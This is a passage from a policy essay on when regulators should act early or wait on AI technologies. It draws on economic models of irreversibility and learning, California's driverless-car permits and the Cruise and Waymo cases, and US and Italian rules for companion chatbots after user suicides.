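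Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product that does more damage the more of it people have consumed, as with a pollutant that builds up. They found that expected scientific progress justifies consuming less now if people's prudence is at least twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is how strongly people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how strongly an uncertain future makes them save.

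Many people would turn down an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. In the form that economists most often use for people's preferences, anyone who would do so should be less cautious today if they expect to learn more tomorrow, leaving irreversibility aside. The case for holding AI back while the science improves is therefore much stronger for harms that nobody can undo than for harms that merely accumulate.

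### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, turns the comparison of errors into a rule for regulators. The rule comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise. A regulator should work out the following ratio:

(chance the technology is safe × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance it is dangerous × cost of a missed harm)

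The regulator should then stop the technology if the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a dangerous technology as from a safe one. In the worked example, a false alarm loses 20 in benefits, and a missed harm causes a net loss of 180, which is the loss of 200 minus those benefits. The ratio is 18.4 ÷ 14.4, or about 1.28.

If the ratio is tiny because a missed harm would be so much worse, almost any evidence would lead the regulator to stop the technology. Waiting for the evidence is then pointless, and the light is red. If the ratio is huge, almost no evidence would be enough to stop it, and the light is green. In between, the decision depends on the evidence, so the light is amber and the regulator waits and monitors.

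The width of the amber range depends on how well scientists can tell safe technologies from dangerous ones. Kaivanto measures this as the gap, in standard deviations, between the average test scores of the safe and dangerous technologies. With the tolerance used in Kaivanto's illustrations, the light is amber for ratios from about 0.57 to 1.75 when the gap is 0.2, and from about 0.04 to 23 when the gap is 1. A regulator with poor tests should therefore decide sooner, in one direction or the other, because waiting for poor evidence gains very little. The same applies to members of the public who do not trust the science. They will treat it as worthless, so small differences in how they weigh the two errors will lead some to red and others to green.

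This fits the Rio wording well. A red light means acting without waiting for scientific certainty, and Kaivanto adds a cost-benefit test before the regulator picks a measure, as Rio's mention of cost-effectiveness requires. Each measure also gets its own colour, because a ban and a reporting duty have very different false-alarm costs. The same evidence could justify imposing a reporting duty immediately but delaying a ban until better tests are available.

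In a regulatory sandbox, a company runs a limited trial of its product under a regulator's supervision. The trial lasts for a fixed time, usually about six months, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term in 2016, and Kaivanto counts 142 sandboxes open worldwide by 2024. One of them, the British medicines regulator's AI Airlock, tests AI systems that serve as medical devices.

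Sandboxes fall under amber because a small trial limits the loss from a missed harm while improving the evidence, so the regulator does not need to stop the product at once. Suppose a tenth of the population tries the technology in the worked example during the first period, and this reveals whether it is dangerous. The trial brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 1.6. The technology then goes to everyone if it is safe, which is worth 9.2. The total is 8.6, compared with 4 from immediate release and 0 from waiting when only use can reveal the danger.

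But this works only if a small trial can cause only a small loss, and a dangerous virus might escape from a trial of any size. Kaivanto also thinks sandboxes are unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, as opposed to particular products built on them. People can use such a model for so many things, including crimes its developer never thought of, that nobody can list the errors and put costs on them. Some models also run on people's own computers, where no supervisor is watching.

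### Two models that give opposite advice

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Todd Lensman and Joshua Gans have applied this kind of reasoning to how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors will not be able to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

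In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. They find that society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster, beginning with the least dangerous sectors.

In one example, they assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, that it will take 20 years on average to arrive. They also assume a 50 per cent chance that a sector using the technology will be unable to stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

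Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption because the danger also grows faster, and the future benefits are so large that a few years of delay hardly reduce them. On these numbers, the first sector should adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. Faster growth justifies this longer wait only where a disaster would do more damage than the technology's output is worth. For sectors where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find the more intuitive result that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

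The delays are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At the slower growth rate, it is only about 6 per cent better after a decade, so society loses little by waiting. A technology that was much better from the start would justify faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since spreading disinformation, for example, can be profitable for a social media platform but terrible for democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage it does to others would fix both problems, but governments may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while leaving the others free to adopt it, is a cruder policy but can still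 improve on no regulation.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a very different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that evidence comes from use. If a third of the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a one-third chance of discovering the harm in the first period, but if nobody adopts it, the harm is not discovered.

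Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 a period and, if harmful, does damage of 100 a period for as long as people use it. Without learning, a government should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. If people can stop using it once they discover the harm, that limit rises to about 18 per cent under Gans's equations. A government should therefore sometimes allow the technology even when it expects a net loss in the first period, because it will find out whether to continue.

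If people cannot stop using the technology, the best policy depends on the government's initial beliefs. A government that puts the chance of harm at 8 per cent would allow full adoption if it could learn nothing, but should allow only about 64 per cent in the first period if it can learn from what happens. One that puts the chance at 11 per cent would refuse adoption without learning, but should now allow about 45 per cent. The table compares Gans's general results for the first period with a world in which nobody learns anything. An optimistic government is one that would adopt the technology on its current beliefs.

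| How society learns | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether more use produces more evidence. Irreversibility does not explain the disagreement, since Gans also finds a reason for delay when adoption is irreversible and the government is optimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that more use does not produce more evidence, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that if early use taught society about the risks, it might justify experiments in a few sectors.

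Environmental economists had already debated this. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent" learning, which happens whether or not anyone builds, from "dependent" learning, which requires building. An oil company has to drill to learn how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting the forest down. They thought only evidence could show which kind of learning applied to a given decision, and that independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental damage.

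Whether people can learn about an AI harm before release probably depends on the harm. Before a model is released, testers can measure whether it helps people make a weapon, but they cannot easily discover in a laboratory how millions of people will behave around a product over several years. Gans gives the example of education, where AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder but also give them new ways to learn, and a short study could miss the long-term effect. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of irreversible adoption, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. If both are right, schools belong in the most difficult part of the table, because people can learn about the harm only through adoption that they cannot reverse.

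Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to learn anything. In the worked example, a trial on a tenth of the population was worth 8.6 if it revealed the truth. On Gans's assumption, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger. A trial that found no danger would then lower the chance of danger only from 8 to about 7.3 per cent, too little to justify releasing the technology to everyone else, and the trial would be worth 0.4 at best. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That is good advice if small experiments reveal much more than their size would suggest, but his formal model does not allow for this.

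In a separate working paper, Gans also found that ex post rules, particularly liability for harm, work better than ex ante restrictions "in many scenarios". This makes most sense where harm is reversible and someone is left to pay for it.

### What the models cannot supply

All these results depend on assumed probabilities. In the worked example, the government should allow the technology if the chance of danger is 5 per cent and wait for the test if it is 6, and few experts on AI would claim to know the risk that precisely. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of experts, about 10 per cent, to include lesser misuses. If they had started from 2 per cent, the slower-growing technology would reach every sector after about 14 years instead of about 43. They say such figures are hugely uncertain.

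The size of the possible loss matters just as much. With an 8 per cent chance of danger, the government in the worked example should wait for the test if that loss is above 135 and allow the technology if it is lower. If the loss were 20,000, nothing else in the calculation would matter. Pindyck found the same difficulty with climate change, where damage may become catastrophic beyond some tipping point but nobody knows where that point is.

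Taleb's argument about ruin in effect treats the loss as infinite. Kaivanto's rule can't handle that, because it requires finite losses that people can trade off against each other. Even when the estimates are finite, Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to fight over every number in the formula. Extinction is also hard to express as lost output. Acemoglu and Lensman note that in a 2023 model by Charles Jones, whether an AI that might kill everyone is worth using depends crucially on how risk-averse people are.

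The models also assume that a single government decides, while in reality several governments and companies decide separately. This could make some of them wait too long. Gans points out that a country can learn from what happens when other countries adopt AI, which gives each country a reason to let another go first.

Countries could also hurry because they expect others to release the technology. Suppose two countries face the choice in the worked example, tests can reveal the danger, and a release by either country would cause the loss of 200 in both. If both wait for the test, each gets 9.2. If one is sure the other will release the technology, it should do the same, because waiting would no longer protect it. When both release, each gets only 4. A country should stop waiting once it thinks the chance that the other will go ahead is more than about one in three.

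In this version, both countries would keep waiting if they trusted each other, so an agreement that let them check on each other might be enough. But if releasing the technology first also brought a prize worth more than 5.2, such as control of the market, each country would do better to release even if it were certain the other would wait. Kaivanto notes that investors have put large sums into general-purpose AI partly because they expect the winner to take the whole market, and cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams in such a race neglect safety to improve their chances of winning.

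## Driverless cars: permits before deployment

Driverless cars are one of the few AI products for which people can roughly estimate the harm from both allowing a dangerous product and delaying a safer one. Police and companies record crashes, so crash data soon reveal a dangerous car. A safer car can save lives only once it is on the road, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, while states were still writing their rules.

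### Two ways of letting the cars in

California allows driverless cars in stages. Since September 2014, a company has needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test a car with a driver behind the wheel. Fifty companies had one by early 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). In April 2018 the DMV added two more permits, one for testing with nobody in the driver's seat and one for deployment, which lets the public use the cars.

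To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires it to have the DMV's permit first. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, companies with the commission's pilot permits must submit data every quarter and may not charge fares. Each company defines the area and conditions in which its cars will drive, and it does not have to prove at any stage that they are safer than human drivers. The permits are ex ante rules, but they work more like a series of increasingly large trials than a requirement to prove safety. They preserve some option value because the state can stop between stages.

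Oddly, the state requires less information once the public is using the cars. A company that is testing must tell the DMV about every crash and every time the car leaves automated mode, but SFMTA notes that a commercial deployment permit requires neither. A federal process rule fills much of this gap. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes wherever they operate.

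Arizona required much less. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing, without creating a special permit. A second order in March 2018 allowed cars with nobody inside if the company certified in writing that they would obey traffic law and could stop safely on their own. In December 2016 Uber had started carrying passengers in San Francisco without a testing permit. California's DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where it needed no special permit. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

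Herzberg's death is weaker evidence for California's permits than it first appears. The car was being tested with a safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and California allowed such testing too. The DMV had given Uber a permit in March 2017, a year before the crash.

Arizona's approach also brought the cars to the public sooner. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let it charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. Some of that gap probably had nothing to do with the rules, because Phoenix is easier to drive in. In the figures Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers there have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile as in San Francisco.

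### The Cruise suspension

The August 2023 decision also covered Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had wanted slower growth because driverless cars had been stopping in traffic and getting in the way of fire engines. The commission sided with the companies, which argued that their cars were already safer than human drivers. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet during the investigation.

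On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then started to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play regulators the full video but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the misrepresentation.

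Because the DMV already had the power to stop Cruise, it did so within 11 days of seeing the full video. It could also stop one company without stopping the rest, so Waymo kept driving in San Francisco. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive than it would be under a general ban. But the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence, and the footage it says it first saw gave it little reason to act. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

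People who favour waiting can fairly point out that the suspension followed an injury, and that the dragging was not what San Francisco's officials had warned about. The officials can reply that they had asked for fewer cars on the road while problems emerged. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, blaming the cost and the competition. The suspension surely contributed, though it is hard to say how much of its effect came from regulation and how much from Cruise hiding the dragging.

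### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of RAND, a US research institute, made the best-known estimate of the harm that delay might cause. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, account for 80 per cent of US driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they reach 80 per cent of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

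The difference of 520,000 lives comes mostly from the 20-year delay. The model also assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions, and releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them. Kalra, whose spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, still thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between beating the average driver and the stricter standard behind the delay. Kalra's concern was that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else.

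Since then, driverless cars have become safe sooner than in RAND's first scenario, at least by the available measures, but they have spread slowly. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271.3 million miles without a driver, through June 2026. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. At the national death rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo is unlikely to have saved more than a few lives so far.

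RAND's estimate is therefore a poor measure of the harm caused by California's caution. The state never required near-perfect cars, and driverless cars are still rare in states with lighter rules. Waymo also reached its current level of safety with a small fleet, which suggests that mass adoption matters less for safety than RAND assumed. The estimate is still a useful warning against a much stricter rule. If regulators had insisted on near-perfection and the cars had needed 20 more years to reach it, the loss would have been enormous.

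### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself. It counts all its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires, and compares them with police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the human figures from the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

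| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, and those results are at least as good. The evidence is about as strong as a company's study of its own product gets. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations.

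The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it shows how Waymo compares with typical driving, but not whether it is safer than a careful, sober driver. Insurance claims provide a somewhat harder test. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo over 25 million miles than for people driving recent models, though that group presumably included some drunk drivers too. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' point that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

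If the figures are right, human drivers in San Francisco have about six more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo, so a precautionary rule that replaces a million of Waymo's miles with ordinary driving causes about six extra injury crashes. This estimate assumes the cars are already as safe as Waymo's record shows, which nobody could have known when the DMV issued the first permits.

Deaths are much harder to measure because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, and people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent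 would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 32 times Waymo's total. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it does not report deaths as a separate category.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles. So if regulators had demanded this kind of proof before deployment, hardly any company could have supplied it. In Gans's terms, society can learn about the death rate only through use. Kalra and Paddock recommended developing other ways to test the cars, along with rules designed to change with the technology.

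### The freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures don't cover freeways, where the company began offering rides to the public in November 2025. It paused those rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo updated the software, and its cars began returning to freeways in late July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

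On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo still paused its freeway rides in other states as well, where the DMV has no authority, but kept driving on city streets.

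Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, both covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a fix. The second concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that NHTSA was investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update that should have prevented it. NHTSA was also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

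The construction-zone incursions were near misses, so whether the ban counts as restraint or precaution depends on how restraint is defined. Schwarz wanted new rules to wait until someone had suffered real damage, and by that standard the DMV acted too soon. prof serious would let near misses trigger action, and could accept the ban without giving up the case for waiting. The ban also fits the weak form of precaution, since the DMV acted against a serious danger without waiting for certainty.

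The terms for lifting the ban are closer to the strong form of precaution. Waymo must now show that it has fixed the problem, so the burden of proof has moved to the company, though only for one kind of road and only after evidence of a fault. The permit system behind the ban was clearly precautionary, because California set it up before driverless cars had a record of hurting anyone. It allowed the DMV to act within six days of the first November incident. But Arizona's governor stopped Uber almost as quickly without such a system, so speed alone is a weak argument for permits.

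The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the incursions were harmless. Even 15 incursions without an injury would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an 18 per cent chance of injury each time. But Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways overall, and if so, the ban will put some passengers at greater risk. Nobody has enough data to tell, and even cars that are safer on average could pose a particular danger to construction workers.

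The best argument for the ban is that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and failed. Letting a company learn from its mistakes makes sense only if it learns from them. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The company can therefore still gain the experience it needs to fix the problem.

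## Companion chatbots: rules written after deaths

Companion chatbots are AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. Unlike driverless cars, they reached the public without permits or mandatory incident reports, and American legislators wrote the first safety rules for them only after users had died. The harm is also much harder to count because nobody keeps a record of private conversations that go wrong, as police do for car crashes.

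### The warning from Italy

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a virtual friend that can also act as a romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop using Italian users' personal data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (Pollina and Coulter, 2023) reported that the authority cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people.

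Journalists had tested the app and found that it gave replies unsuitable for children, and app store reviewers had complained about sexual content. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali added its own checks in its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*. Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block people who said they were under age. The Garante also thought that a product meant to change people's moods could be riskier for fragile users. The order recorded no injury and did not mention suicide, so its evidence was mostly measured capability, with some user complaints.

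The order was precautionary, but the authority issued it under the EU's existing data protection rules, so someone who wants to leave AI under existing law could accept it. In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* lists. Luka had to ask for users' ages, stop rejected children from entering another date of birth, and draw up a plan to keep under-18s out. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. The EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the EU's board of data protection regulators, reports that the age checks still had several deficiencies. Acting early had produced some safeguards, but they were weak and came from only one company.

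### From the first deaths to the first laws

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

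Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. His parents sued in August, claiming defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Date | Event | Months since the Italian order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Italy's authority acts against Replika | 0 |
| March 2023 | La Libre reports the Belgian man's death | 2 |
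| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, 13, dies in Colorado | 9 |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | 13 |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | 21 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | 26 |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI | 31 |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | 32 |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's first companion law takes effect | 33 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | 35 |
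| 10 September 2026 | California's governor signs a stricter chatbot law | 43 |
| 28 October 2026 | New York's governor signs a ban on a dozen chatbot features for minors | 45 |

Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* identifies New York as the first state to require safety measures for AI companions. The New York law took effect 33 months after the Italian order and 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death. The Italian authority issued its binding order within weeks of the press tests because it already had the power to act.

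Some of the American delay arose because legislators did not know about the harm, not because they had decided to wait. Juliana Peralta died three months before Sewell Setzer, but her parents did not sue Character.AI until September 2025. A legislator waiting for realised harm in early 2024 would not have known that it had probably already happened.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed such laws by June 2026. Congress has been slower. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In June the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package,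 setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators who called the House package "toothless".

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish it on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

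An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.

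Legislators could have written most of these rules in 2023. The Italian order contained evidence for the duties on sexual content and the warning about minors. It contained no evidence that users mistook Replika for a human, so the argument for making operators disclose that a chatbot is AI would have been that a notice costs little. The order did not support a suicide protocol either, but the Belgian case did a few weeks later. Search engines already showed crisis lines to people who searched for suicide, and asking chatbot companies to do the same would have cost them little even if the Belgian widow was wrong about the cause of her husband's death.

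The three-hour reminder is different because nothing known in 2023 supported that interval, and there is still little evidence for it. The annual report is a process rule meant to produce evidence, so it needed hardly any to justify it. But the report contains fairly little information. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, or only that the company had become better at noticing them.

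Unlike the Italian authority in June 2023, SB 243 does not require operators to find out which users are minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that it is unclear what counts as knowing a user's age and how far the law applies to general-purpose chatbots. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters because of the changes.

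The audit requirement returned within a year. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed legislation requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A law he signed that month, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that companies that fail to act could be liable.

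New York's October 2026 law goes further in regulating chatbot design. For users under 18, it bans chatbots from claiming to have emotions, flattering the user or encouraging secrecy, among other things. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, companies must check ages by several methods, at least one of which must not require government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

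California and New York both revised their companion chatbot rules within about a year, which is evidence against a claim that opponents of early rules often make, that legislators never revise them. But both states made their rules stricter, so the revisions are not evidence that either would relax a rule that turned out to be useless.

### What the studies can establish

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was around 1.2 million people. ChatGPT's responses matter a great deal when so many people in danger talk to it, but the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT put them in danger. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year,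 so OpenAI would find many such users even if ChatGPT were harmless.

Counting deaths has the same problem. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die in an average week, and some would have talked to it beforehand. The number of cases therefore proves very little, and the families' lawsuits depend on what the chatbot wrote in each one. If a chatbot with that many users raised or lowered their suicide rate by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year, an effect that would be very hard to find in national statistics.

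In the best-known experiment, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100 (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

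The differences between the assigned groups were small or absent. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever group they were in. That pattern gets the most attention, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none. Participants used it for about five minutes a day on average, far less than the hours that the families describe, and the trial was far too small and short to detect any effect on suicide.

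Other experiments have compared using a chatbot with not using one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. This is decent causal evidence of a small, short-term benefit. But loneliness also fell in the control group, and the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and they may have been the ones who liked the chatbot.

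Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average in the people who used Therabot, much more than in those who waited. Staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, however, so a commercial companion without such monitoring may not do as well.

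In a study published in November 2025, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice from AI. About 13 per cent had sought it, and 93 per cent of those had found it helpful. These answers are weak evidence about the worst outcomes, because people can find advice helpful without benefiting from it, and someone who has died cannot answer a survey. None of this research shows how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or whether they prevent more deaths than they cause.

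### The case for having waited

That uncertainty is a good reason not to have banned companion chatbots in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion, and a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adult users said one had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, a ban could have led to deaths that nobody would have attributed to it.

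Sudden restrictions can also hurt existing users. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic conversations from Replika, and some users were so upset that moderators of its Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka later restored the feature for existing users. It is unclear how much the Italian order influenced the removal, but users had formed attachments that a regulator could easily overlook.

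Broad wording is another danger. When Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm. That standard is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and Newsom feared that it might lead to a total ban. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports a similar complaint from civil liberties groups about the GUARD Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that another federal bill would take decisions away from parents.

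Lawsuits changed products before any companion law took effect. Character.AI announced new safety measures the week Garcia sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed, and that October the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Someone who favours waiting can fairly claim that ordinary product liability achieved more than SB 243 initially required.

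### Whether liability came soon enough

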